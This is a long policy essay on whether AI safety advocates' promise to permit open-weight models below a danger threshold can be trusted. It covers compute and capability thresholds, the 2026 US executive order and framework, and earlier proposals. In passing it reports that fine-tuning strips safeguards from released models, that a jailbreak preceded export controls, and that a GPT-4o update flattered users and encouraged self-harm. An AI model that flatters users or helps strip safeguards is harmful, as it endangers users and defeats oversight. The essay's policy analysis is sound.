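# Whether open-source advocates can trust AI safety advocates' promise to allow open models below a danger threshold

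## What safety advocates offer and what open-source advocates doubt

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions or trillions of them, and they come to hold much of what the model has learned, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep the weights of their strongest models on private servers and let customers use the models through an app or a programming interface. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it privately and alter it. People often call these open-weight models open-source AI, although most releases leave out the training data and code.

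AI safety advocates, who work to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, have long worried about the publication of powerful models. But many of them accept or welcome the open-weight release of models that lack certain dangerous capabilities, a position called conditional openness. Many open-source advocates distrust this position. They expect that once a government has the means to enforce any danger threshold, somebody will lower it, reinterpret it or find a new reason for it.

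### Why a release is final

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading them more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A host can delete its own copy of a model, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

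Safeguards do not survive release well either. Users can switch off filters that run outside the model. Refusals trained into the model last longer, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a few new examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Some developers try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model before they publish it, but researchers have broken the best of these methods with as few as ten unrelated training examples, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Once one skilled team has removed a model's safeguards, it can repost the model for anyone to use.

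The benefits of open models come from the same loss of central control. Researchers can inspect the model's insides, a hospital can keep patient data on its own premises, and no supplier can withdraw the product. The danger to weigh against these benefits is marginal risk, the extra harm a model makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools. An open model that only repeats what is cheap and available elsewhere adds very little risk, though Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't make that comparison systematically.

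### What a threshold measures

A threshold determines which models or companies a rule applies to. Lawyers call these "covered" models or developers. Most thresholds are based on computing, ability or money.

A compute threshold counts FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that a computer performs during training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares two such thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, while a 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers can estimate compute before training and that outsiders who monitor data centres may be able to verify it. But compute predicts risk poorly because it doesn't reflect how a model spreads or who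 uses it. Compute thresholds also go out of date as better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of training compute.

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. Anthropic's internal policy, for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This kind of threshold is much closer to the harm people care about, but much harder to measure. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model could give such help, which is a weaker claim than finding that it could. For an open model, testers also have to estimate what a skilled outsider could get the model to do after training it further.

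Financial thresholds use the cost of training or the size of the company. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 set its threshold at a training cost of $100 million. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments combine a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. Financial thresholds are easy to check and spare universities and startups. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against relying on the developer's size, because a small company can build a highly influential model, citing the Chinese firm DeepSeek as an example.

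Thresholds use compute and money as proxies for capability, and capability as a proxy for danger. When a proxy becomes less accurate, someone has to decide whether to reset the threshold, and most of the distrust is about that decision.

### The offer

The clearest statement of conditional openness is a 27 July 2026 post by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had just approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models. Anthropic had not signed an industry letter urging Washington not to restrict open models.

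Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and give value to businesses, developers and researchers. He argued that banning American firms from using Chinese models would miss the people he worries about, because bad actors are seldom legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment concerns whether a model reliably does what its developers intend). He wrote that the tests should show whether open models are riskier. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another,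 usually stronger model.

Amodei gave no number or test score at which a model becomes sufficiently capable, and he did not say what should happen to an open model that fails. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, also found the wording ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If so, a promise that covers only models without such abilities will soon exclude the best open ones. Measurements by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, support him. On cyber tasks, two leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

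Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argued that Anthropic would ban everything that makes such models good, and pointed out that the company had never released one itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* includes the common charge that Anthropic wants to protect its business from cheaper rivals. Amodei had anticipated that charge and argued against a ban on the grounds that it would shield American companies from competition. Mandatory testing could still burden a small rival more than a large one, depending on where the threshold is set.

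Other versions of the offer set very different thresholds. Ryan Greenblatt is an AI safety researcher whose main fear is that AI systems escape human control. In a forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he says the benefits of releasing open models probably outweigh the harms even if the models could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly by raising the annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. But outside researchers could use the weights to study how to keep AI under control, and the public would see sooner what AI can do. He gives these benefits weight because he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. He advises people who share his priorities not to campaign against such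 releases, though he chooses not to campaign for them either.

Greenblatt thinks open release will probably become harmful once models can speed up algorithmic progress in AI by perhaps 1.5 times, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. He also considers opposing open releases earlier, while they still do more good than harm, to set a precedent. He rejects this mainly on tactical grounds, since it would mean a big fight over a request that its backers only half believe in, for a doubtful gain. Open-source advocates can take some comfort from his conclusion, but the passage also confirms that some opponents of open release argue from precedent.

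Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, argue that a model's openness should depend on its demonstrated safety. They would let most models stay fully open. If a frontier model exceeded defined safety thresholds but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, under controls. Others might experiment in a "sandbox", where they could use the model without holding its weights. They say a developer that cannot release a model safely should not release it at all. They set no numerical threshold for any tier and want government safety institutes to lead the work on thresholds. They also accept that, as capabilities rise, some models may eventually be unsafe to release at any tier of openness.

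Their burden of proof differs from Amodei's. Read literally, his rule is that a model stays in the "public good" class unless it has a dangerous capability, while theirs is that it stays closed until there is credible evidence that its developer can control the risks. When tests are inconclusive, as they were for Opus 4, the two rules could lead to opposite decisions about release.

Support for conditional openness also comes from inside the open-weight industry. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework jointly for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for staged or restricted release and a red zone in which the developer suspends release. They argue that each line should be set at a lower capability level for open models than for closed ones, because a closed provider can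 watch its users and cut them off. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners examined the model first, then access widened, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### The doubt, in premises

Two weeks before Amodei's post, Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, predicted in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) that the US government's threshold for reviewing models would shift over time, but far more slowly for open models than for closed ones. He expected this because closed models are easier to secure and their makers lobby more effectively.

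1. A threshold needs an authority to set it and to judge which models cross it.
2. An authority that can set a threshold can change it.
3. The pressure on the authority runs towards tightening.
4. So whoever accepts the authority accepts more restriction than the stated threshold.

The authority in the first premise could be a regulator or a government testing unit, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. It could also rely on an independent assessor, a body outside the developer that tests a model and reports on its risks. Developers can restrain themselves, as Z.AI did, but one company's restraint does not bind others. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants the government to ban models that fail their safety assessments and to enforce the ban through hosting sites and cloud companies.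 Critics worry about this kind of enforcement because a takedown order can be used against any model, for any reason. How much this premise should worry open-source developers depends partly on how far they trust the available assessors.

In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, the machine-learning researcher and educator Andrew Ng used the second premise to argue against SB 1047. The bill would have created an unelected five-person board, and Ng objected that it could arbitrarily change the computation threshold at which fine-tuning a model brought a developer under its oversight. He saw the board as a target for regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they regulate, often by shutting out competitors. A legislature can instead write the threshold into the statute, but a later legislature can amend it. Defeating the premise would take a precommitment,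 a step taken now that makes a promise difficult or impossible to break later. The evidence to examine is the statutory wording and the legal limits on binding future lawmakers.

Safety advocates have a partial answer that doesn't require anyone to commit in advance. Governments can restrict open models without an agreed threshold, as the Trump administration was considering in July 2026, and rejecting the offer doesn't reduce that power. Rejecting it does prevent a standing system of tests, lists and orders, which would make each further restriction easier to impose.

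The third premise is the most open to dispute. Ng and Lambert support it with arguments about lobbying. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights and reports that most safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral too, supports it by predicting that the government will panic and ban everything after the first deaths from an AI-assisted attack. The events of summer 2026 count against the premise, because lobbying then led to looser oversight. MacCarthy reported in August that Washington's new voluntary review programme apparently left out open-weight models altogether, partly because Nvidia and the Little Tech Association had campaigned for them. But an exemption from a voluntary programme gives little protection, and MacCarthy was writing to have it reversed. The fate of thresholds in earlier bills, the falling cost of training and the growing importance of competition with China are all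 relevant to whether the pressure over a longer period is towards tighter or looser limits.

Even if all three premises hold, taking the offer may still be better than refusing it. If Alexander is right about panic after an attack, open-source advocates who refused a negotiated threshold would face a ban with no exemption for less dangerous models. Lambert answers that new habits motivated by fear are hard to undo. Both sides therefore fear an irreversible mistake, which for safety advocates is the release of a model that nobody can recall and for open-source advocates is a system of control that nobody will dismantle.

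### Moving the goalposts and principled revision

Safety advocates can tighten an agreed threshold without breaking their promise. A change is a principled revision if the original justification, applied to new evidence, requires it. Tightening the threshold for a reason that the original justification did not include is moving the goalposts.

Suppose a law covers models above 10^25 FLOP because models of that size can help a novice make a pathogen. Training methods then improve until 3 × 10^24 FLOP is enough to produce the same ability. Lowering the line to that figure is a principled revision, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* expects compute thresholds to need such revisions very often. Now suppose the regulator extends the law to a weaker model because its Chinese developer distilled an American one. Nothing about the pathogen risk has changed, so the regulator has abandoned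 its original standard. MacCarthy describes real officials with this motive, who suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. They had not agreed to a threshold beforehand, so they broke no promise, but their reason for restriction had nothing to do with a danger threshold.

Safety advocates can loosen or tighten a threshold in good faith. Tse and colleagues suggest that thresholds for open models might rise as the community gets better at finding and countering threats, and Greenblatt would reconsider his line if researchers basically solved the problem of AI systems with the wrong aims. But Greenblatt tolerates open weights partly because outside safety researchers use them, and a commenter replying to *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* found little sign that safety researchers had worked with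 DeepSeek's full-size models, as opposed to much smaller ones. If the commenter is right, Greenblatt's own reasoning puts the line for large models lower than he drew it, and a developer who had relied on the higher line would lose just as much as if it had been lowered in bad faith.

Outsiders can tell the two kinds of change apart only when the original justification is specific enough to compare with the new one. Critics can hold Greenblatt to his 1.5-fold speed-up, but the terms "dangerous capabilities" and "demonstrated safety" are so broad that a regulator could present almost any later tightening as an application of the original rule.

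## How a threshold can tighten after it is set

Somebody has to change the threshold, whether or not the change is principled. Depending on the rule, that may be a legislature, an agency or a single official, and some of them are much easier to stop than others.

### Five routes

The most visible route is an amendment. A legislature could lower a statutory threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, and the law would then also cover every model trained with an amount in between. Opponents can lobby the other chamber or ask for a veto, and voters can see who voted for the change. An executive order is easier to change because a president can replace it alone, though Congress can override the new order by statute and a court can strike it down if the president lacked the authority. Sometimes technical progress makes a fixed number obsolete, which gives lawmakers a legitimate reason to amend it.

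Lawmakers can also put an agency in charge of keeping the threshold current, which lets the agency lower it without another vote. A US agency that writes binding rules normally has to publish a draft, take comments and defend the result in court, and the statute may limit how far it can go. Andrew Ng's complaint about the board in SB 1047 was about this kind of delegation.

Third, an official can tighten a threshold by interpreting the same text differently. Suppose a rule applies to "dangerous" models, and the official has always taken that to mean models that help a novice make a pathogen. After a month of serious cyberattacks, the official starts to include models that are good at finding software flaws. This requires no vote or notice and can happen one model at a time, so other developers may hear of it late or never. A developer can sue if the rule is binding, but can only refuse to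 take part if the rule is voluntary.

Fourth, whoever granted an exemption can withdraw it, so that the same threshold applies to models that used to be exempt. The firms that benefit from an exemption know who they are and have a reason to fight for it, so an exemption tends to have better defenders than a vague adjective does. But officials can leave an exemption in place and restrict the same models under a different law.

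The fifth route is to raise the threshold more slowly for open models than for closed ones. Suppose a government reviews every model that scores above 100 on some scale of capability. A year later, officials have grown comfortable with stronger closed models and raise the threshold to 130 for them, but only to 105 for open models. Meanwhile, the best open models have improved from 90 to 110. Their developers, who were previously free of review, now face it even though their threshold rose, while a closed model that also scores 110 goes on sale without review. On the other four routes, open-source advocates are defending the status quo, but here they would have to win a change, which is usually harder than blocking one.

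### Volokh's mechanisms

Open-source advocates also believe that having one threshold makes a stricter one more likely. Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, analysed arguments of this kind in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Harvard Law Review, 2003). He defined a slippery slope as a first decision, which you may like, making it materially more likely that other people will later make a second decision, which you oppose. This can happen even if the two decisions are easy to tell apart, because the people who make the second one may not care about the difference.

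The mechanism that best fits AI rules is that one policy can make a later one cheaper. One of Volokh's main examples is gun registration, which takes nobody's gun but gives the police a record of where the guns are, so a later government could confiscate them at lower cost. AI testing could work the same way. Suppose a government laboratory costs $100 million to build and another $10 million to extend to open models, and legislators think testing open models is worth $30 million. They would not build the laboratory for open models alone, but once it exists for closed models, they would vote to extend it without having changed their minds.

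Testing open models may take almost no extra effort, since testers can download published weights but need a developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased closed model. A testing laboratory helps much less with enforcement, because officials cannot recall a published model they find dangerous. Testing also makes leniency easier, since a frightened government that might otherwise ban harmless models by guesswork can measure their hacking ability and clear them.

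Volokh also described how laws change attitudes. Most people don't have time to study a policy, so they treat a law's existence as some evidence that its principle is sound. A voter who knows that the government reviews closed models may come to see review before release as normal and wonder why anyone is exempt. Something similar could happen within the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all given models to CAISI for security testing before President Trump ordered a new system of voluntary reviews in June 2026, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. The summary predicts that taking part in the new reviews may also become an industry norm.

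Two of Volokh's other mechanisms apply directly to exemptions. In the first, some people prefer no rule to a rule for everyone, but prefer a rule for everyone to one that applies to them and not to their rivals. A closed developer with those preferences might resist review until it arrives and then lobby to extend it. In the second, a rule that people can easily evade creates demand for a stricter one. If the best open models match closed ones on cyber tasks after four to seven months, as the UK AI Security Institute measured, then reviewing only closed models gains only a few months, and officials who want the review to be effective have a reason to include open ones.

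Other parts of the article fit less well. Volokh thought that people overlook small changes, so many small steps can go further than one big one. The federal measures of 2026 were large and the press covered them heavily, though changes made in secret could also escape objection. Volokh also argued that a first rule can weaken opponents of the second. A gun law, for example, might leave fewer gun owners to vote against the next one. An exemption for open models should do the opposite, because more businesses will come to depend on the models it protects.

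### The order of 2 June

The US government set its own threshold in the summer of 2026. After Anthropic announced in April that its model Mythos had advanced hacking abilities, White House officials drafted an order. They planned for President Trump to sign it on 21 May, but postponed the ceremony because they feared the order would hurt American competitiveness. Trump signed it in private on 2 June, after officials had cut the proposed government review period from 90 days to 30.

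The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does the government's electronic spying and protects its secret networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

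This is the delegated route without most of the usual checks. The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities". The threshold is classified, and officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The NSA director must consult colleagues but does not need their agreement. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini concluded that developers who take part have little ability to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and there is no defined standard. The director could raise or lower the threshold without the public finding out, and the president is the obvious person to stop that.

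The disclaimer in section 3(c) offers limited protection because it restricts only what officials may do under that section. Under section 5(c), the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers noted that the disclaimer does not address export controls, and thought a model designated for its hacking abilities would be a strong candidate for such controls.

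On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, which forced Anthropic to withdraw both from public access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said that officials had relied on no formal testing or agreed threshold. A report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, apparently led to the decision. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog found that the export rules fit the case poorly, partly because Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights in May 2025.

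OpenAI followed on 26 June, launching GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to de facto licensing, because no company will treat a request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The article grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that officials could act with no public standard and no route to court.

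A writer at Just Security, a law and policy site, expected the courts to block any mandatory permitting scheme that lacked plausible statutory backing. That is reassuring about formal licensing, but less so about voluntary requests, because a company that has agreed to wait has nothing to sue over.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* makes an argument about the order that Volokh might have made. It points out that section 3(c) rules out an "FDA for AI" but also prepares the way for a mandatory system by providing for a government benchmark for danger, which such a system would need to be workable. Taft's lawyers likewise expect that the benchmark may inform later regulatory or procurement standards. Yet the harshest action of the summer did not rely on the benchmark. Officials restricted Mythos and Fable on 12 June, about seven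 weeks before their own deadline for setting a threshold.

The longer history also complicates the slippery-slope argument. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order, with its reporting threshold, on his first day in office in 2025. Sixteen months later he signed an order that the NYU Stern Center considers a sturdier foundation for reviewing models. CAISI had survived the change of president under a new name, but Trump gave the decisive role to the NSA. A new model with alarming abilities led to the second federal threshold, and the first doesn't seem to have done much to cause it. Where rising capability causes both rules, refusing the first would not have prevented the second. This is the strongest reason to doubt that open-source advocates protect themselves by rejecting a threshold.

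### The August framework and its exemption

On Monday 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time, and the next day officials showed it to selected companies. In Axios' *Scoop*, people briefed on the meetings describe a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but they found no clear definition of those capabilities or risks. Various officials, rather than a single office, would carry out the reviews. The framework excluded open models and stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after their release. The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* cites a Bloomberg report that the exemption extended to Chinese models.

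The assurance about released models promises little. It does not mention the period before release, the only time when a government could keep an open model off the internet, and it applies only to this framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists other measures that officials had considered against Chinese models. One was the Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence. Another was a rule that would let American companies host such models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials would justify these measures partly by complaints about distillation and competition with China, which are separate from hacking risk.

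The exemption began to look temporary within a day. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, a report for the conservative Daily Signal, wrote on 5 August that officials had told the industry they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. Some participants had complained of getting little guidance, and others replied that the framework would evolve with the technology. The same day, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that initially exempt open-weight models might have to undergo review if they later achieved a breakthrough in capability.

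Withdrawing the exemption after such a breakthrough could be principled, depending on why officials granted it. At a meeting about the review programme on 9 June, a representative of Reflection AI, an American company that planned to release open models, had argued for exemptions based on capability, according to coverage that Lambert quotes. If officials exempted open models because they were weaker, the exemption ought to end when they catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution saw another motive, telling Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. If that was the reason, a stronger open model would be more welcome, and withdrawing its exemption would mean officials had changed their minds. The White House did not publish the framework, so outsiders can't check a later change against the original reason.

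Some open-weight developers were unsure whether they wanted the exemption. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, found that some people saw an advantage in facing fewer regulatory obstacles than the leading labs. Others feared that customers would move to closed models that looked "government-approved". If that happened, the exemption would leave fewer businesses with a reason to defend it, which is the effect on political power that Volokh described.

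Little of this became clearer in the autumn. A coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. On 9 September, Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the August preview. On 29 September, six companies, including Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). That gave another group of senior officials a possible say over any threshold.

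In mid-October the framework was still secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covered among the questions nobody outside could answer. By early December officials had announced no decision to add open models or to exclude them permanently. Under a secret framework, the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the exemption still stands.

### Would review loosen more slowly for open models?

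Lambert wrote his essay on 12 July, after the restrictions on Anthropic and before anyone outside the government knew that open models would be exempt. He made two separate predictions. He first predicted that the government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model meaningfully stronger than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, and that the occasion to do so would arise within six months. He also predicted the fifth route, in which a government that reviews models loosens its threshold more slowly for open models than for closed ones.

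Lambert's forecast of a ban within six months looks wrong so far. Later in July, Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, which is roughly the kind of release he expected to trigger a ban. The government has not imposed one, and in August the White House exempted open models from review. About five weeks of the six months remain.

The exemption doesn't refute the prediction about unequal loosening, which applies only once the government reviews open models. It does weaken one of Lambert's two reasons, which were that closed-model companies lobbied far more effectively and that open models lacked an economic champion. The framework ended up covering the closed companies but not the open ones. Mitchell reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary the week before. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who runs open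 models, so open models do have a very large economic champion.

His other reason, that closed models are easier to secure, is more convincing. The government could loosen its restrictions on GPT-5.6 in stages. A small group of partners had the model for about twelve days while officials watched, and then the officials agreed to a broad launch. If something had gone wrong, OpenAI could have shut off access. An open developer can show a model to vetted testers first, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, but it then publishes the weights all at once and can't take them back. A careful official would therefore want more evidence before raising the threshold for open models, even without lobbying or hostility to openness. Many safety advocates would agree with Lambert's prediction for this reason and consider the different treatment principled. Tse and colleagues already recommend lower thresholds for open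 models.

Lambert would answer that closed models are less secure than this assumes. He points out that outsiders got unauthorised access to Mythos while Anthropic was still limiting it to a private test, and argues that such leaks spread dangerous abilities faster than the laborious fine-tuning of a huge open model. He also doubts that an American limit would achieve much, since bad actors could still get the same open model from abroad. The jailbreak report that apparently led to the June controls supports his first point, because it concerned a closed model. But because that model was closed, Anthropic could withdraw it when the government demanded it.

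The wording of the August framework also bears on the prediction, because "state of the art" is a relative standard that rises automatically as the best models improve. If officials only deleted "closed-source" from the definition, open models that trail the leaders by several months would mostly stay outside it, and the threshold would rise at the same speed for everyone. For it to loosen at different speeds, officials would have to set a separate threshold for open models or read "state of the art" to mean the best among open models. They could easily make either change in secret, but if the rule were published, open-source developers could at least see the change and object.

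## What past proposals show about threshold changes

Open-source advocates rely on past proposals as well as predictions. Safety organisations have been proposing thresholds since 2023, and some of the early ones would have stopped developers from publishing models that were already in wide use. The thresholds mostly rose over the next two years, but some began to fall in 2026.

### The proposals critics remember

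In January 2024 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn disputed the common reassurance that safety groups wanted to restrict only a few future models and had never tried to ban existing ones. The essay, reproduced in the newsletter Ben's Bites (2024), lists groups whose proposals would have blocked the release of Llama 2, Meta's open model from July 2023.

The most prominent is the Center for AI Safety, known for a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It had sent draft rules to a US agency that was collecting advice on AI policy. The rules classed a system as "powerful" if it met any one of several criteria, including 10^23 FLOP of training compute, about 80 billion parameters (weights) or a score above 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. Meta had used more than 10^23 FLOP to train Llama 2, and some fine-tuned versions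 scored above 70% on MMLU. The centre also planned to update the compute figure as algorithms improved, which 1a3orn points out means lowering it.

The essay quotes those measures word for word but only summarises the attached duties, which 1a3orn says would effectively have banned open release. The evidence for the numbers is therefore stronger than the evidence for an effective ban.

The Center for AI Policy, a separate lobbying group in Washington, defended its thresholds in public, so outsiders could see them change. At its launch in 2023, it wanted a new federal agency to license "frontier" models, and one of its criteria was also a score of 70% on MMLU. Thomas Larsen, then its director, explained on a forum that he had set the threshold just above Llama 2's score of 68.9%. He thought there was little point in regulating weaker models when anybody could use Llama 2 instead. But another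 criterion covered any model trained on more than a trillion tokens, or fragments of text, which included Llama 2. When commenters objected, Larsen dropped that criterion and promised to exempt existing open models. He also said the group might raise its benchmark threshold, since better open models would probably appear before any law passed.

By January 2024 the group had raised its threshold well above the first version. According to 1a3orn, developers could not publish the weights of "high risk" models, now defined as those that used more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP or scored above 85% on MMLU. This would still have ruled out Falcon 180B, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, and kept open models below GPT-4's score of about 90%. Six months later, Meta published an open model that scored above 85%.

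Larsen's reasoning should worry open-source advocates more than his numbers. He thought that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, but he set the threshold well below that level of danger so that the agency would have authority over any model that might prove dangerous. He planned a fast-track exemption for clearly harmless models. But he also hesitated to give up the government's ability to stop the best open model from improving, because someone might build on that model if governments ever tried to halt AI progress. His threshold marked where the government's authority would begin, so his proposal would not have fit a promise to allow every model below the danger level.

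In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy published a full model bill, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*. The bill would at first have left models below 10^24 FLOP unrestricted. Developers of models above that threshold would have had to register their training plans and test the models monthly. If a model scored 80% on any of a set of benchmarks, its developer would have had to stop and apply for permits. The bill exempted existing systems.

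For open models above the higher threshold, the bill required officials to weigh benefits as well as risks, without deciding automatically. Mowshowitz, who supports strict rules for advanced AI, thought this would change little. The criteria for a deployment permit included plans to trace the model's use, prevent risky modifications and shut the model down if necessary. Nobody can do these things once a model's weights are published, and by his count an open model would completely fail five of eight considerations. He approved of that result, although he thought the 10^24 threshold was too low.

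The bill's revision clause would have required the head of the new agency to review the thresholds for high-concern systems by 1 September each year and fix any that were not "adequate". Mowshowitz wanted the review to ask whether each threshold was still necessary too. As drafted, the official had a duty to correct a threshold that was too lax, but no clear duty to correct one that was too strict. The bill never became law, but its drafters wrote the kind of clause that open-source advocates accuse safety advocates of planning, one that favors tightening thresholds over loosening them.

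1a3orn's other large example is The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a proposal for the EU's AI Act. 1a3orn reports that its "Type 2" models started at 10^23 FLOP or 68% on MMLU, a threshold that again included Llama 2, and that their providers had to be able to withdraw a model after deployment. The Future Society's own summary estimates that about ten providers made models in the strictest tier, compared with more than 400 providers of generative AI systems. Meta was one of the few companies training large models. A rule that affects a tiny share of AI developers can therefore still stop the release of the open model that most people build on. The summary also proposes using compute as a stand-in for a model's capabilities, "to update over time until better metrics are available", but doesn't specify whether updates would raise or lower the threshold.

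Some of the other entries are only remarks, which are weaker evidence than a drafted rule. The head of SaferAI was comfortable with open models up to roughly the first Llama. Members of PauseAI suggested that governments approve training runs above a certain size, for example one billion parameters. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities, called for urgent government action to stop the release of Llama 2.

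Scott Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten that a few safety organisations have proposed policies incompatible with open weights, but says they all treat this as collateral damage. A developer who can't publish a model is blocked either way, but the distinction helps predict how a group will respond to objections, because people who restrict open models only as a side effect have less reason to resist an exemption. Larsen quickly agreed to exempt models that were already public, but he openly wanted to stop future open models from advancing, so for his group the restriction was not entirely a side effect.

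Safety advocates didn't agree on which future models should be allowed. In autumn 2023, on a forum where many of them write, one participant complained that open-source advocates kept attacking the idea that current models posed a significant biological risk, which they said nobody serious believed. Another replied that someone who had worked on a recent paper about AI and pandemics had just asserted that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth. The second participant found it very unclear which future systems safety advocates would permit, and thought this explained much of the worry about them. The answer was that researchers should work out which models are safe before anyone releases something irreversible. That is a reasonable research plan but a poor basis for an offer, because open-source advocates would have to accept a threshold that nobody had yet chosen.

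### SB 1047 and its two kinds of threshold

The Center for AI Safety soon backed a threshold a thousand times the one in its 2023 proposal. Its affiliated Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which matched the federal reporting rule.

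Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety plan, build in a way to shut the model down, and not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

The early drafts also had a second criterion. The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered any model that could reasonably be expected to have "similar or greater performance" on general benchmarks compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This fixed the level of ability the bill covered, while the compute needed to reach that level could fall. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a developer in 2027 would need only an eighth of the compute, 1.25 × 10^25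 FLOP, to match a 10^26 model from 2024. The bill would cover that smaller training run without anybody voting to lower the 10^26 figure.

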